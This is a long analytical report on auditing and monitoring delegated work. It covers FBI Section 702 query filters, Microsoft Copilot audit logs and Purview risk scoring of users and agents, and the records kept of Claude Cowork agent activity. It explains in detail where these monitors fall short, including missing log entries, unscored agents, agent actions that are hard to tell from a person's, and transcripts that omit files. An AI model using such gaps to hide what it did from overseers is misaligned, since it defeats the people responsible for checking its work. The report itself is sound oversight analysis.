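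The board never voted on the staff report. It had one member at the time and needs three to conduct oversight business. Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objecting that such a board is neither multi-member nor independent. This is a reason to be cautious about the staff's conclusions, but less so about the compliance rates, which come from the Justice Department's audits.

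The Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants searches for Americans to require court approval, objects to the rates themselves. Its staff argue in Just Security that the audits covered only searches the FBI had identified as U.S. person queries, which never included the filter's searches. The reporting year runs from December to November and the filter was in use until early 2025, so the totals for 2024 and 2025 are incomplete. Earlier totals were incomplete too, but nobody knows how far back.

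Some invented figures show how much this could matter. If auditors review *n* searches and find that a share *c* complied, and a further *u* searches went unrecorded, then the true rate of compliance lies somewhere between

*cn* / (*n* + *u*) and (*cn* + *u*) / (*n* + *u*).

The first figure is the compliance rate if none of the unrecorded searches complied, and the second is the rate if all of them did. If 5,000 audited searches were 98.5% compliant and another 500 went unrecorded, the true rate is between 89.5% and 98.6%. If 5,000 went unrecorded, it is between 49% and 99%. The government has not published a value for *u* and may be unable to.

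The true rate within the range depends on the rule. If FBI staff mostly used the filter for good reasons, the share of searches with a proper purpose could be near the top. The share with the required reasons and approvals is probably near the bottom because, according to the Just Security article, the National Security Division acknowledged that staff were unlikely to have followed those rules for searches they did not think of as queries.

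The audits also miss some ordinary searches. In December 2024 the government told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court about 2,275 U.S. person queries, along with 56 that agencies had wrongly recorded as not involving an American. The court concluded that the FBI still needed to improve its records.

The argument about overlapping results is only partly convincing, because the employee was allowed to open the teacher's messages but might not have found them among 2,000 others. The filter let him assemble one American's correspondence in a few clicks, which is what the approval rules exist to control. The board's staff have a point about scale, though. The filter reached only the messages of the chosen target or case, whereas a search for the teacher's address could cover everything the FBI holds under Section 702, so one use of the filter was probably less intrusive than one ordinary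 query.

So the 98.5% is good evidence about searches that FBI staff typed in and labelled correctly, but no evidence about the filter. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI no longer seemed to be running improper searches on the scale of a few years earlier. But the inspector general also found the FBI's audit office understaffed, and could not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past", as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports.

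### The sealed ruling of March 2026

The court addressed filters again on 17 March 2026, in an opinion that the government has kept secret and the public knows only through press reports. The American Prospect (2026) quotes a New York Times report of 9 April that the judge renewed the programme for another year but objected to tools that agencies had created to help analysts process messages. According to IBTimes UK, which summarises reports in the Times and Wired, the judge found that narrowing a set of results to one American's messages counted as searching for that person, and ordered the agencies to rebuild their filters. Analysts had reportedly used the filters without the required approvals, written reasons and records.

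The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), which relies on reports in the Times and the Washington Post, adds that the FBI had been using another, similar filter, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the National Security Agency and the Central Intelligence Agency had similar tools. This is hard to reconcile with the account that the FBI now logs each use of its filter as several queries. The two accounts may concern different tools, or the court may have wanted more than the Justice Department's changes provided. The staff report doesn't resolve this because, although it came out sixteen days after the ruling, it deals with procedures that the court approved in 2025.

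Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told colleagues in April that the court had found "major compliance problems" and that the administration was considering an appeal. The Times later reported that the Justice Department was appealing. By late October no outcome was public.

The administration has also resisted publishing the opinion. The committee's Republican chairman and Democratic vice-chairman asked for it by 15 May but did not get it. Federal law gave the government until 13 September, 180 days after the ruling, to declassify the opinion or publish a summary of its legal conclusions. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported on 24 September that the government had missed this deadline too. On 26 October Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded the opinion and, by 6 November, the names of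 the officials responsible for the delay. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, sued ODNI for the opinion near the end of Congress's post-election session.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, after the House of Representatives rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Collection continues under the court's March order, which lasts until March 2027. The administration is therefore asking Congress to renew the law while withholding the ruling that keeps the programme running. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has told a congressional hearing that the bureau's queries are "over 99 percent compliant". Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (2026) contrasts this claim with the reports about searches that agencies never logged.

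### When an AI system does the reading

Campaigners have begun to raise the same concern about AI. Matthew Guariglia, an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Salon that a person once had to read intercepted data and draw conclusions from it, but a computer can now do both. More than two dozen organisations made a similar argument in a letter against renewing Section 702 through the annual defence bill. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* (2026) quotes their warning that AI makes it cheaper and easier to analyse Americans' data at scale. Neither article describes a case of an agency using AI to get around the query rules.

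The definition of a query may not cover some searches done by AI systems. Suppose an FBI employee asks an AI system to read the target's 2,000 messages, summarise his contacts and flag anyone who deserves a closer look. The system returns a paragraph about the teacher in Ohio, though nobody typed her address or picked her from a menu. A query must use a term to retrieve data, and in a U.S. person query that term must be likely to identify an American. If the only term was the foreign target's account, it's unclear whether this would count as a search for the teacher, even though the employee may learn more from the paragraph than from the 25 messages.

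The AI system also differs from the filter in that it singled out the teacher itself. An employee who picked her from the filter's menu had decided to look at her and could have written down why. The employee using the AI system had never heard of her, so he had no reason to give beforehand. A rule requiring a reason before the search would not work in this case. An agency could instead require one before he opens her messages or asks a follow-up question about her, but by then he would already have read the summary.

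### Defining a search by what the person learns

The query rules failed to catch the filter because staff applied them only to terms typed into a search box. A more durable rule would be that the organisation should record a search for a person whenever a tool gives someone a set of information about that particular person, whether the user typed a name, clicked on a menu or asked an AI agent. According to press accounts, the court took roughly this view in March 2026, when it held that narrowing results to one American's messages was a search for that American.

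The same rule would help the two analysts' employer. A monitor that records results would show that each analyst had received the prices and expiry dates for 400 customers, even if their agent had run only one search. It still could not tell the analysts apart, but if the second one joined a competitor, her former employer would know what she had seen.

Taken literally, though, the rule covers too much. Anyone who reads a foreign target's messages learns something about all 80 of his correspondents, and nobody could write a justification for each American among them. If the paperwork is already pushing FBI staff to read by hand, more paperwork would probably push more of them to do so. It seems better to record everything that reaches the user, but require a reason and an approval only when a tool singles someone out. That would still leave some awkward cases. For example, a filter for messages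 that mention Toledo names nobody, but it singles out the teacher if she is the only correspondent who lives there.

An organisation can catch many such problems by checking, before it releases a tool, whether a new feature produces the same information as a search that already requires a record. If it does, the organisation can make the feature leave the same record. The Justice Department checked the FBI's filter this way only after staff had started using it, and took about six months to reach an answer.

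## Microsoft 365: recording and scoring what assistants do for employees

Employers can already buy software that keeps the kind of record the FBI's filter did not. Microsoft 365 is a subscription that includes Word, Outlook, the Teams chat service and SharePoint, where companies store shared files. Its AI assistant, Copilot, uses those files to answer employees' questions, and each exchange creates an audit entry listing the files Copilot used. Another Microsoft product, Purview, stores these entries and can score employees and agents for signs of insider misuse.

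### From a request to an audit entry

Suppose the first of our two analysts asks Copilot to summarise the prices and expiry dates in her department's contracts. Copilot works with her permissions, so it can only draw on files she could open herself. If a sensitivity label encrypts a file, Microsoft says she needs the right to extract its content as well as the right to view it for Copilot to use the file.

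Copilot finds the contracts through Microsoft 365's search index, and a language model then writes the answer from the retrieved text. Administrators can hide a SharePoint site from general searches with a setting called Restricted Content Discovery, but when Microsoft tested this, Copilot could still find a file the user had recently worked with.

The audit entry usually covers one prompt and its response. According to Microsoft, the entry gives the user, the time and the app, and its AccessedResources field lists each file, email or other item that Copilot used. For each item, the field gives the name, the location, any sensitivity label, and whether Copilot read, created or modified it. The field also shows whether a company policy blocked the item and whether Copilot detected planted instructions in it. If the analyst used a custom agent, the entry includes the agent's name and version.

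A Copilot entry improves on an ordinary file log because it identifies both the person and the software, and it groups the files under the request that led to them.

However, the entry identifies the prompt and response only by ID number, so an investigator has to look up the text elsewhere. Microsoft 365 keeps the text in the user's mailbox, where eDiscovery, Purview's tool for legal searches, can find it. Microsoft also offers a separate way to export it. For custom agents that companies build with Copilot Studio, Microsoft promises only that Purview "attempts to retrieve" the chat text. The entry also omits the device the analyst used, according to Microsoft, and has no field for the purpose of the task.

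The list of accessed files can omit a document that someone used with Copilot. Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* gives two sample entries from December 2023. In one, from a chat, AccessedResources lists a Word document that Copilot read. In the other, someone was using Copilot inside a document about elephants, and AccessedResources is empty. The document appears instead under Contexts, a field for whatever the user had open at the time. An investigator who wants to know which employees used Copilot on contract 0117 should check both fields. This may be slow, because Microsoft tells investigators to export the results and filter them offline to search by accessed file.

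The entries also expire after 180 days, or 365 with Microsoft's more expensive E5 licence, according to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026). If a competitor started to undercut the company's prices eight months after the analyst's request, the company would no longer have the entry unless it had E5. It might still have the prompt, because companies set the retention period for prompts separately.

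### When entries are missing

A list of files can be used to clear somebody only if it is complete. The AI Incident Database entry *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* reports that a flaw let some file access go unrecorded until Microsoft fixed it on 17 August 2025. The entry relies on a single report. According to its summary, the security researcher Zack Korman told Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft rated it "important" but chose not to notify customers or list it in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

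Missing entries do not weaken the entries that remain. If the log shows that Copilot read contract 0117 for an employee, that is still good evidence. But the absence of an entry tells an investigator less than it did. Suppose the investigator thinks, before looking at the log, that there is a probability *p* that Copilot read the contract for this employee, and that the log misses a share *q* of such readings. If there is no entry, the probability becomes

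*pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*).

If the probability that the file was read starts at 50%, finding no entry in a complete log reduces it to zero. If the log misses a tenth of readings, the probability is still 9%, and if it misses half, 33%. Microsoft's customers cannot do this calculation for the period before the fix, because they don't know *q*. The missing entries may also not have been scattered at random. If a whole task went unrecorded, there would be no partial list of files to make anybody suspicious. The gaps also hurt innocent employees, because someone wrongly accused of reading a file before August 2025 can no longer use the log to prove that she didn't.

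One reason to notify customers is that Microsoft's repair only fixed future records. A hospital or a bank may have closed an investigation because the log showed nothing, and only Microsoft could tell it that the log was unreliable at the time. There is also a case for saying nothing. Microsoft runs the service and repaired it centrally, so customers had nothing to install, and a detailed notice might help someone find similar flaws. But Microsoft has written to customers about much smaller changes to the same field. In *AccessedResources field populated in Purview for Meeting Copilot Interactions* (2024), it told them when the field would begin to include links to meeting recordings.

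If the report is right, Microsoft should have told its customers once it had fixed the flaw. A short notice could have given the affected dates and type of record without explaining how the flaw worked. Customers would have needed it quickly, because audit data kept for 180 days would soon expire. The last of that data from before the fix expired in February 2026, including records of other activity that might have helped customers work out what was missing.

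### How Purview calculates a risk score

Audit entries are mostly useful to someone who already has a question. To find possible misuse without one, a company can turn on Insider Risk Management, the part of Purview that scores people and agents. It works in several steps:

1. An administrator selects indicators, which are the kinds of activity to count, such as downloading files from SharePoint or sharing them outside the company. Microsoft leaves all of them off by default.
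2. The administrator creates a policy from a template and chooses whom it covers.
3. Purview waits for a triggering event. Microsoft explains that until one occurs, the policy does not evaluate a person's activity unless somebody adds them by hand. A resignation date can be a trigger, and so can a serious alert from data loss prevention software. Since 2025, Microsoft has also let companies use risky AI activity as a trigger.
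4. Purview then counts the person's activity over a review period, which can include time before the trigger, as Microsoft notes. The administrator can set thresholds for each indicator, and the number of events affects the score. Unusual behaviour can raise it further.
5. If the activity is serious enough, Purview raises an alert, and an analyst decides whether to open a case.

Purview also looks for sequences of activities, which Microsoft sorts into collection, obfuscation, exfiltration and clean-up. Microsoft gives the example of a user who downloads files, renames them to look less sensitive and saves them to a portable device. Each step has ordinary explanations, but the steps are more suspicious together. Delegating work to Copilot can shorten the sequence. If Copilot reads the contracts and writes a summary, there may be no downloads to count as collection, and the user doesn't need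 to rename the summary because it is a new file.

Microsoft lets companies write data loss prevention rules for Copilot, but the score's indicator for data loss prevention alerts does not currently count alerts that come only from those rules. A company that wants Copilot use to affect the score therefore also needs one of the templates for AI.

The score does not show whether anyone did anything wrong. Microsoft has said that "data signals only get you so far", and that investigators, human resources staff and managers must determine whether unusual behaviour was malicious. Microsoft's *Insider Risk Management triage agent* describes a more recent AI tool that helps them by ranking alerts according to their content and the "potential intent" behind them.

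### Separate scores for people and agents

Two of the templates deal with AI. The "Risky AI usage" template mainly scores people. It checks for visits to generative AI websites and for sensitive information in the prompts and responses employees exchange with Copilot or other agents. It can't detect the visits unless the company installs an extension in employees' browsers.

The "Risky Agents" template scores the agents themselves, if a company built them in Copilot Studio or Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers. It counts risky prompts an agent receives, sensitive responses it produces, sensitive SharePoint files it opens, risky websites it visits and files it shares outside the company. It also compares each agent's activity with its usual level for the day. Neither template blocks anything by itself, according to Microsoft's *Deploy Risky AI and Risky Agents Policies*.

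An agent's score seems to have little direct effect on the score of the person it serves. Purview lists users and agents in separate sections. An agent's page shows its risk level next to its owner's name, but Microsoft does not describe any rule by which one score raises the other. A person's prompts to an agent can count towards that person's score, while the actions the agent then takes count towards its own.

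The owner may not be the person who made the request, either. Suppose someone in the IT department builds an agent that fifty salespeople share, and it normally reads 4,000 files a day. The second analyst's request for 400 contracts raises that by only 10%, which may not stand out. If the agent normally reads 40 files a day, the same request raises the total to 440 and will probably cause an alert, but the alert will show the IT employee's name. To find out who made the request, the investigator has to check the audit entries, which record the user.

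Microsoft's sign-in system can block agents that it rates as high-risk. But PowerDMARC, an email-security company, notes that when an agent works with an employee's own permissions, the rule applies to the employee, so the agent's risk level has no effect.

### Who can see the names

By default, Purview hides names from the analysts and investigators who review alerts, so John Smith might appear as ANON2340. Microsoft says this helps prevent bias. Administrators who write policies cannot investigate cases. Investigators cannot write policies, though an administrator can let them adjust thresholds. A log records what all of these people do in the system, including whose activity they look at.

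A company can find the name behind a pseudonym in several ways. Microsoft's *Manage username privacy in insider risk management* explains that an administrator can turn pseudonyms off, which reveals the names of everyone with a current or past match to a policy. Names also remain visible in the details of some files and in alerts that a company exports to other systems. An analyst with the right permission can reveal the name in a particular case.

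In spring 2026 Microsoft announced that analysts would be able to read the AI prompts and responses connected with an alert while the user's name stayed hidden. heise online's *Microsoft Purview*, a critical German report, compared the plan to a square circle and presented it as a new power to unmask users. But according to the notice itself, which itelio's *Microsoft Purview Insider Risk Management* reproduces, users stay pseudonymous unless an authorised analyst takes a permitted step to identify them. The criticism is still partly justified, because prompts are often personal. A prompt such as "Rewrite my appraisal, I run renewals for the Leeds office" identifies its author without that step.

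Administrators must explicitly choose whom the policies monitor, and Microsoft describes the whole system this way. But cloudscout.one's *Microsoft Purview compliance portal* describes an optional feature, user analytics, that covers all eligible users, including those under no policy, so a company that turns it on monitors nearly everybody.

### What is available, and for which agents

Microsoft repeatedly changed its release dates for the scoring of agents. The public preview began in December 2025. An early version of the release notice, preserved in itelio's *Microsoft Purview*, gave December 2026 for general release. In January, the notice from Microsoft (2025) gave the end of April 2026 instead, and a later notice from Microsoft (2026) moved the date to the end of May and then to the end of July. On 13 July, the status of the roadmap entry from Microsoft (2025) changed to "Launched",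 although the entry still included an apology for a delay until April.

So the feature is available to ordinary commercial customers. For US government customers, Microsoft (2026) planned a release in July but still listed the work as "in development" on 9 June. Microsoft's documentation still marks the Risky Agents template as a preview. The documentation may be out of date, or the template may be unfinished even though the wider feature has launched.

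The scoring of agents requires a Microsoft 365 E7 or Agent 365 licence. Agent 365 is Microsoft's system for managing agents, some of which have their own accounts, much as employees do. What a customer gets then depends on where the agent came from:

| Who or what acts | Audit entries | Risk score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot, for an employee | Included | The employee's, if a policy covers them |
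| An agent built in Copilot Studio or Foundry | Included | The agent's, under a default policy |
| An agent with its own Agent 365 account | Included | The agent's, if an administrator adds it to a policy |
| Another company's agent | At extra cost | None, as of November 2025 |

The last row is based partly on *Announcing New Microsoft Purview Capabilities to Protect GenAI Agents* (Ranganathan, 2025), which says Purview lists other companies' agents in its inventory but gives risk levels only to agents built with Microsoft's tools.

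The third row is easy to overlook. Ranganathan wrote that autonomous agents would "inherit the same protections and organizational policies as users", but Microsoft's later instructions require administrators to name each agent in a data loss prevention policy or put it in a group that the policy covers. For risk scoring, Microsoft's *Configure agent-specific risk detection controls* states that agents do not inherit coverage from broader policies, and that an agent nobody has added produces no risk signal even while it is leaking data. A dashboard with no alerts could therefore mean either that the agents are behaving well or that nobody is scoring them.

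Microsoft also warns that Agent 365 can "silently undermine" policies that companies wrote for human users. For example, new content from an Agent 365 agent does not inherit the sensitivity labels of its sources, so an agent's summary of confidential contracts would have no label unless someone added one.

*Purview Insider Risk Management*, a page by the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft, lists a September 2026 report, "A Dog's Breakfast", on these governance features. Microsoft's own documentation seems to support that description.

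### Copilot and its competitors on the same files

Employees can also connect other companies' AI tools to Microsoft 365. On 18 May 2026 Microsoft compared Copilot with ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise, all of which can read SharePoint files with a user's permission. Testers gave each tool a link to a file and the prompt "Summarize [file name]", and changed the file's protections between tests. The results cover eleven conditions.

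None of the four tools could open a file that the user had no access to. They differed more on the protections that companies add to these basic permissions. When a data loss prevention policy prohibited Copilot from processing a labelled file, Copilot did not read it, but the other three tools did. In a few of the tests with encrypted or restricted files, one or two of the competitors also returned some content that Copilot withheld. However, when the user was allowed to read an encrypted file, only Copilot could open it.

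Microsoft was testing its competitors' products, and the paper recommends Copilot. The data loss prevention result is also less damning than it looks, because the policy in that test barred Copilot from processing the file. It's not surprising that it didn't stop other companies' products. A fairer test would have used a rule that applied to all four, if customers can write one.

Claude did not decrypt an encrypted file in the plain test, but it showed a preview of one when the testers added a policy restricting Copilot. This is odd because an extra restriction shouldn't give a tool more access. The two tests probably differed in some other way, or the tool's behaviour varied between attempts. Microsoft does not say how often it repeated each test. The products have probably also changed since May, as the paper warns they may.

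The broader warning, which does not depend on these results, is that once a tool outside Microsoft 365 has received a file's text, the customer's administrators have less control over who keeps it and what the logs show. Some connectors also copy files to the outside company's servers in advance, and the copies can have outdated permissions until the next update. Microsoft wants its competitors to log which files their tools access, for which user, and what the tools store, and to let customers export those logs.

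That is a reasonable demand, but the comparison tested only which files the tools could open, not what they recorded. Microsoft also says customers should be able to learn "for what purpose" content left, but Copilot's own audit entries have no field for purpose. At best, an investigator can find the prompt and infer the purpose from it.

### The two analysts under Purview

Purview cannot distinguish the two analysts on the morning they make their requests. Their audit entries list the same 400 contracts. If Purview recognises the contracts' contents as sensitive, both analysts may score for "receiving sensitive responses from Copilot", one of four AI indicators that Microsoft names, and their scores will be the same. The triage tool that ranks alerts by potential intent would process two identical prompts.

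Two weeks later the second analyst resigns. If the company has connected its personnel records to Purview, her resignation date triggers the template for data theft by departing users. Purview then starts scoring her activity, including what she did in a set period before she gave notice. Texas A&M University's *Insider Risk Management*, a guide for the university's staff, describes this as an increase in "monitoring sensitivity" once human resources marks someone as leaving. The first analyst is still working on her renewals, so the template does not score her.

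Even then, the 400 contracts may not raise the second analyst's score, because the template covers downloads, printing and copying to personal storage, and she saved a summary in a company folder. Her resignation gives an investigator a reason to look through her Copilot entries, but her score might stay low until she moves the summary out. Microsoft suggests connecting personnel records to the Risky AI usage template as well, which should help because that template takes Copilot's responses into account.

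Companies that don't connect their personnel records can instead use the deletion of an employee's account to trigger the scoring. The deletion comes late, and sometimes it never happens. In Rob Juncker's story about the agent that copied a OneDrive, nobody disabled the former employee's account, so this trigger would not have started the scoring.

The resignation trigger also treats every departing employee as a possible thief. As an invented example, suppose a company loses 1,500 employees a year, 30 of whom take data with them, and a policy flags anyone who made a bulk request to Copilot shortly before leaving. Suppose 80% of the thieves and 40% of everyone else made such a request. The 40% may well be realistic, since people who are leaving have to write handover notes, and an agent that can summarise two years of files is useful for that. The policy would then flag 24 thieves and 588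 innocent people a year, so about one in 25 of the people flagged would have taken data.

About twelve alerts a week is a manageable workload, and the ratio is much better than the 1% monitor's across all delegated tasks. But investigators will read through the final weeks at work of nearly 600 people who did nothing wrong. Other templates also cover employees who are not leaving. One starts scoring employees after a poor performance review, a change in job level or a message with threatening language, which Microsoft calls "disgruntlement indicators". An employee could therefore come under closer monitoring after a bad review, even if she hasn't opened any unusual files.

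### The missing error rates

Microsoft does not appear to have published a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for any of these templates. Without these rates, a customer cannot do the base-rate calculation for Purview or compare it with a competitor's product. The rates depend on each customer's thresholds and on what its employees do, but Microsoft could still publish results for the default settings or the range that its customers see.

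A customer can measure the false-alarm rate by investigating every alert over a set period. If alerts wrongly flag 60 employees in a workforce of 10,000 over three months, the rate is about 0.6% a quarter. The calculation can use the whole workforce because nearly all employees are innocent. This rate cannot be compared with the earlier ones, which were per task, because Purview scores a person or an agent over a period of time.

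The detection rate is much harder to find, because nobody investigates the misuse that a monitor misses. A company could ask trusted staff to carry out harmless imitations of theft and count how many cause an alert, but it would need many of them to get a precise estimate. If the monitor caught 18 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 68% to 99%. The result would also apply only to the kinds of theft that the testers thought of.

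## Claude Cowork: watching an agent on an employee's own computer

When an employee asks Copilot about a file in SharePoint, Microsoft runs the assistant, stores the file and writes the audit entry. Claude Cowork, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, also works with files on the employee's own computer and with services that other companies run. Each of these places may record part of a task, but none records all of it.

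### What Cowork does

An employee describes a task, connects the folders Cowork may use, and can then do something else while it works. Cowork reads and writes files in those folders, runs programs it has written, uses a web browser, and exchanges data with business services such as Salesforce and Outlook. It can also repeat a task on a schedule.

Employees can send Cowork instructions from a phone, either by starting a session in Claude's mobile app or by using Dispatch. CyberScoop's *Your AI agent could become your biggest insider threat* describes Dispatch as relaying commands from the phone to the agent on the employee's desktop computer. According to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), Dispatch had appeared on a business plan by September 2026, although Anthropic's documentation still limited it to individual plans.

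A session runs either on the employee's computer or on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that in a local session, the agent's main program runs directly on the employee's computer, while any code it writes runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one. In a cloud session, the program and the code both run on Anthropic's servers, and the agent reaches the employee's files by sending requests to the Claude app on their computer.

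Suppose the first analyst has 200 of her contracts in a folder on her laptop and the other 200 in Salesforce. She uses her phone to ask Cowork for the summary, and the task runs in the cloud. Her laptop can record that the Claude app opened 200 files, but not what she asked for. Salesforce can record that her account viewed 200 contracts, but not that the same task also used files on a laptop. Anthropic has the request and the summary, but only the parts of the files that reached its servers.

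### Four places to look

Companies have a practical reason to know what each record contains. DTEX's *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity* (June 2026) warned that Cowork could speed up data theft by an insider. DTEX sells software that monitors employees' computers, and its first recommendation is to deploy its own product.

| Where the monitor is | Program | Files | Destination | Instruction |
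| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The employee's computer | Yes | Many of those opened there | Yes | Partly, if it decrypts web traffic |
| The company network | Sometimes | Only with decryption | Yes | Only with decryption |
| A connected service | Not reliably | Those in that service | Exports and shares from that service | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Those in the transcript | Those in the transcript | Yes |

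Monitoring software on the computer gives the most detail about local work, because it can record which programs start and which addresses they contact. If it also decrypts web traffic, it can capture the agent's messages to Anthropic, which DTEX says contain the agent's steps and goals almost word for word. But it can't capture what someone types on a phone, and DTEX admits that its product did not directly show which files Cowork had read.

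Until recently, companies' security software could not show what happened inside the virtual machine either. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* now describes a beta feature that lets companies run that software inside the virtual machine on Mac and Windows computers. The feature does not cover cloud sessions.

A company can see from its network traffic when a computer contacts Anthropic and how much data it sends. Unless the company decrypts that traffic, it can't see whether the data is a long report or a folder of contracts. In a cloud session, Cowork's requests to a connected service come from Anthropic's servers, so they may never pass through the company's network.

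The logs of connected services are good evidence of which records an account opened, but they may not show that an agent opened them. When Cowork works through the employee's browser, it can use a session she has already logged in to. Anthropic says this traffic also appears to come from her device, even if she is directing the work from a phone. According to CyberScoop, downloads from a service like SharePoint may not stand out, because some people regularly download sensitive files.

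### Telling the agent's actions from the employee's

An investigator may need to know whether a person or an agent opened a file, because a suspected employee may say that the agent did it. Techzine's *CrowdStrike Falcon update makes the endpoint the hub for AI security* reports that CrowdStrike, another monitoring vendor, considers agents' behaviour virtually indistinguishable from that of legitimate users. DTEX agrees that telling them apart is difficult, but claims that several signs can help. Both could be right, since the file openings look alike but the events around them can differ.

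The most useful sign is which program started which. Monitoring software can record this as a chain. If the analyst opens contract 0117 herself, the chain might run from the Windows desktop to Word. If Cowork opens it, the chain starts at the Claude app, which launches a command-line program in much the same way every time. DTEX claims this sign is highly precise in companies that don't expect such activity, but gives no figures. Where the company has approved Cowork, the same chain appears all day and, DTEX acknowledges, adds to the noise.

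The chain can also show the wrong program. DTEX found that Windows had attributed a file created by Cowork to Windows' own core software. Another kind of agent works by simulating mouse clicks and keystrokes. In DTEX's *Uncovering the Top Risks of AI Agents and How to Mitigate Them*, such an agent's activity looked the same as a user's, including the program that appeared to have started it. The main clue was that the agent's own program had started just beforehand.

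Timing is weaker evidence. An agent tends to open files in bursts and contact its provider at regular intervals, but so do backup and file synchronisation programs. A finance clerk's monthly script that combines 400 workbooks will produce much the same pattern. An agent that must wait for approval may work no faster than a person.

Monitoring software can also check whether anybody was using the keyboard or mouse. If 400 files open while nobody touches either, a person probably didn't open them one by one, though they may have started a copy and left the computer. Keyboard or mouse activity doesn't prove that a person opened the files either, because Cowork lets people carry on with their own work. An analyst may be typing an email while the agent opens her files.

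Suppose a company's computers produce 1,000 bursts of fast, unattended file reading a day. Backups, virus scanners and synchronisation cause 900 of them, employees' own scripts cause 80, and Cowork causes 20. A rule that attributes every burst to an agent would be right 2% of the time, or 20% if the company first excluded the programs it knows cause the 900. To distinguish Cowork's 20 bursts from the scripts' 80, the company needs a reliable record of which program started each burst. Even then, it has only found 20 delegated tasks, and probably all of them are legitimate.

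Cowork's own event records are better evidence of what the employee knew, because they show whether she approved an action, rejected it or had already given permission for it. If she clicked "approve" before the agent emailed a file, she can't easily claim that she knew nothing about it, although people do approve requests without reading them. In "Automatically approve" mode, Anthropic uses an automated classifier to decide on many of the actions, and a record of the classifier's decision is weak evidence of what she knew.

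### What Anthropic records, and since when

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warned that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which lets companies retrieve records of how their staff use Claude. It told companies that needed an audit trail not to use Cowork for regulated work. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* described the same gap. Anthropic then added Cowork to the Compliance API, and Harmonic Security dates the general release to 26 August.

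By late November, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could retrieve transcripts of both local and cloud sessions. A transcript contains the employee's prompts, Claude's replies, and Claude's tool calls (such as a request to read a file) with their results. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* explains that the company compiles local transcripts from the messages that reach its servers, so they show what Claude was asked and what it returned, "not what occurred on the device".

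This limitation matters for bulk work. To summarise 400 contracts, Cowork might write a short program that opens all of them and prints only the prices and dates. The transcript would contain the program and the printed lines, but might not list the 400 files. Security software on the computer, or inside the virtual machine, is better suited to counting them. Transcripts also replace PDFs and images with placeholders, and by default they keep only the first 10,000 bytes, or a few pages, of each piece of text that a tool returns. An investigator can request about a hundred times as much.

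Placeholders also mark many of the messages whose content is unavailable, so an investigator can at least see that something is missing. Microsoft's customers had no such warning when Copilot's audit entries went missing. But a session that ended before the company turned on the Compliance API doesn't appear at all, so the lack of a transcript from June would not show that an employee did nothing wrong.

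Anthropic keeps the transcripts of local sessions for six years unless the company sets a different period. For organisations that use its settings for US medical-privacy law, the limit is 30 days. Harmonic Security reported in September that Anthropic captured no local sessions for these organisations, so this coverage seems to be new. Cloud sessions have no default retention period, and the Compliance API can't return a session once it has been deleted, so a company that may need cloud sessions as evidence should export them regularly.

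Anthropic lists each run of a scheduled cloud task under an agent's ID and records the person who started it in a separate field. Filtering cloud sessions by the analyst's user ID will miss these runs, so an investigator has to search the other field as well.

Companies on the Team or Enterprise plan can also receive a live stream of events in OpenTelemetry, a standard format for monitoring data. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that a label on each event identifies the prompt that led to it, so an investigator can collect everything Cowork did in response to one request. The stream includes the folders that employees connect, but current versions of the app include the text of prompts and the paths of individual files only if an administrator turns this on. Some older versions include them by default, so a company could be collecting its employees'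 prompts without having decided to. The stream never includes this content for sessions that begin on the web or in the mobile app, so the company has to rely on the transcripts for those sessions.

Anthropic's audit log is much less useful here. According to Harmonic Security, its export still had no event types for Cowork in September.

Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* says a shared account identifier lets companies match the event stream with Compliance API records. Anthropic does not describe a shared identifier for the logs of services such as Salesforce, so an investigator may have to match those logs by account and time.

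When DTEX published its warning in June, a company could have detected this kind of theft through activity on the computer, the logs of the connected services, or the event stream if it had set one up. But it could not have retrieved the instruction through the Compliance API, and DTEX's software could not read instructions sent from a phone. An Enterprise customer can now find those instructions in the transcript.

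This is probably the most important change of the year, because the instruction can settle questions that the other records leave open. CyberScoop points out that without prompts it may be impossible to tell whether an agent went wrong by itself or followed a malicious instruction. DTEX also mentions, with few details, an investigation in which nothing directly linked an insider to activity on the company's servers, and the turning point was the insider's conversation history.

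### The two analysts' computers

Suppose both analysts use Cowork on an Enterprise plan with the Compliance API turned on, and each has the same 400 contracts in a folder on their computer. Monitoring software shows the Claude app running under each analyst's login. The transcripts contain the same request and nearly the same summary. Even if the company perfectly separates the agent's actions from the analysts' own, it learns only that both analysts delegated the work.

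The records become more useful if the second analyst then moves the summary. If she asks Cowork to send it to a private address, the transcript will contain that request, and the event stream may show whether she approved the action. If she uploads the file herself, software on her computer may show that she was using the keyboard and that the Claude app was not involved, which would make it hard for her to blame the agent.

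The transcript is also kept longer than Copilot's audit entries. The company could still look up years later which prices the second analyst had received, unless it has shortened the retention period.

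## Access credentials that name both the person and the agent

When Claude Cowork works through an employee's browser, a service such as Salesforce receives only her login, so its log names her and not the agent. A company can avoid this by giving the agent a credential that names both the employee and the agent. An internet standard has described such credentials since 2020, but most of the work on adapting it to AI agents is still in draft.

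### Tokens and borrowed logins

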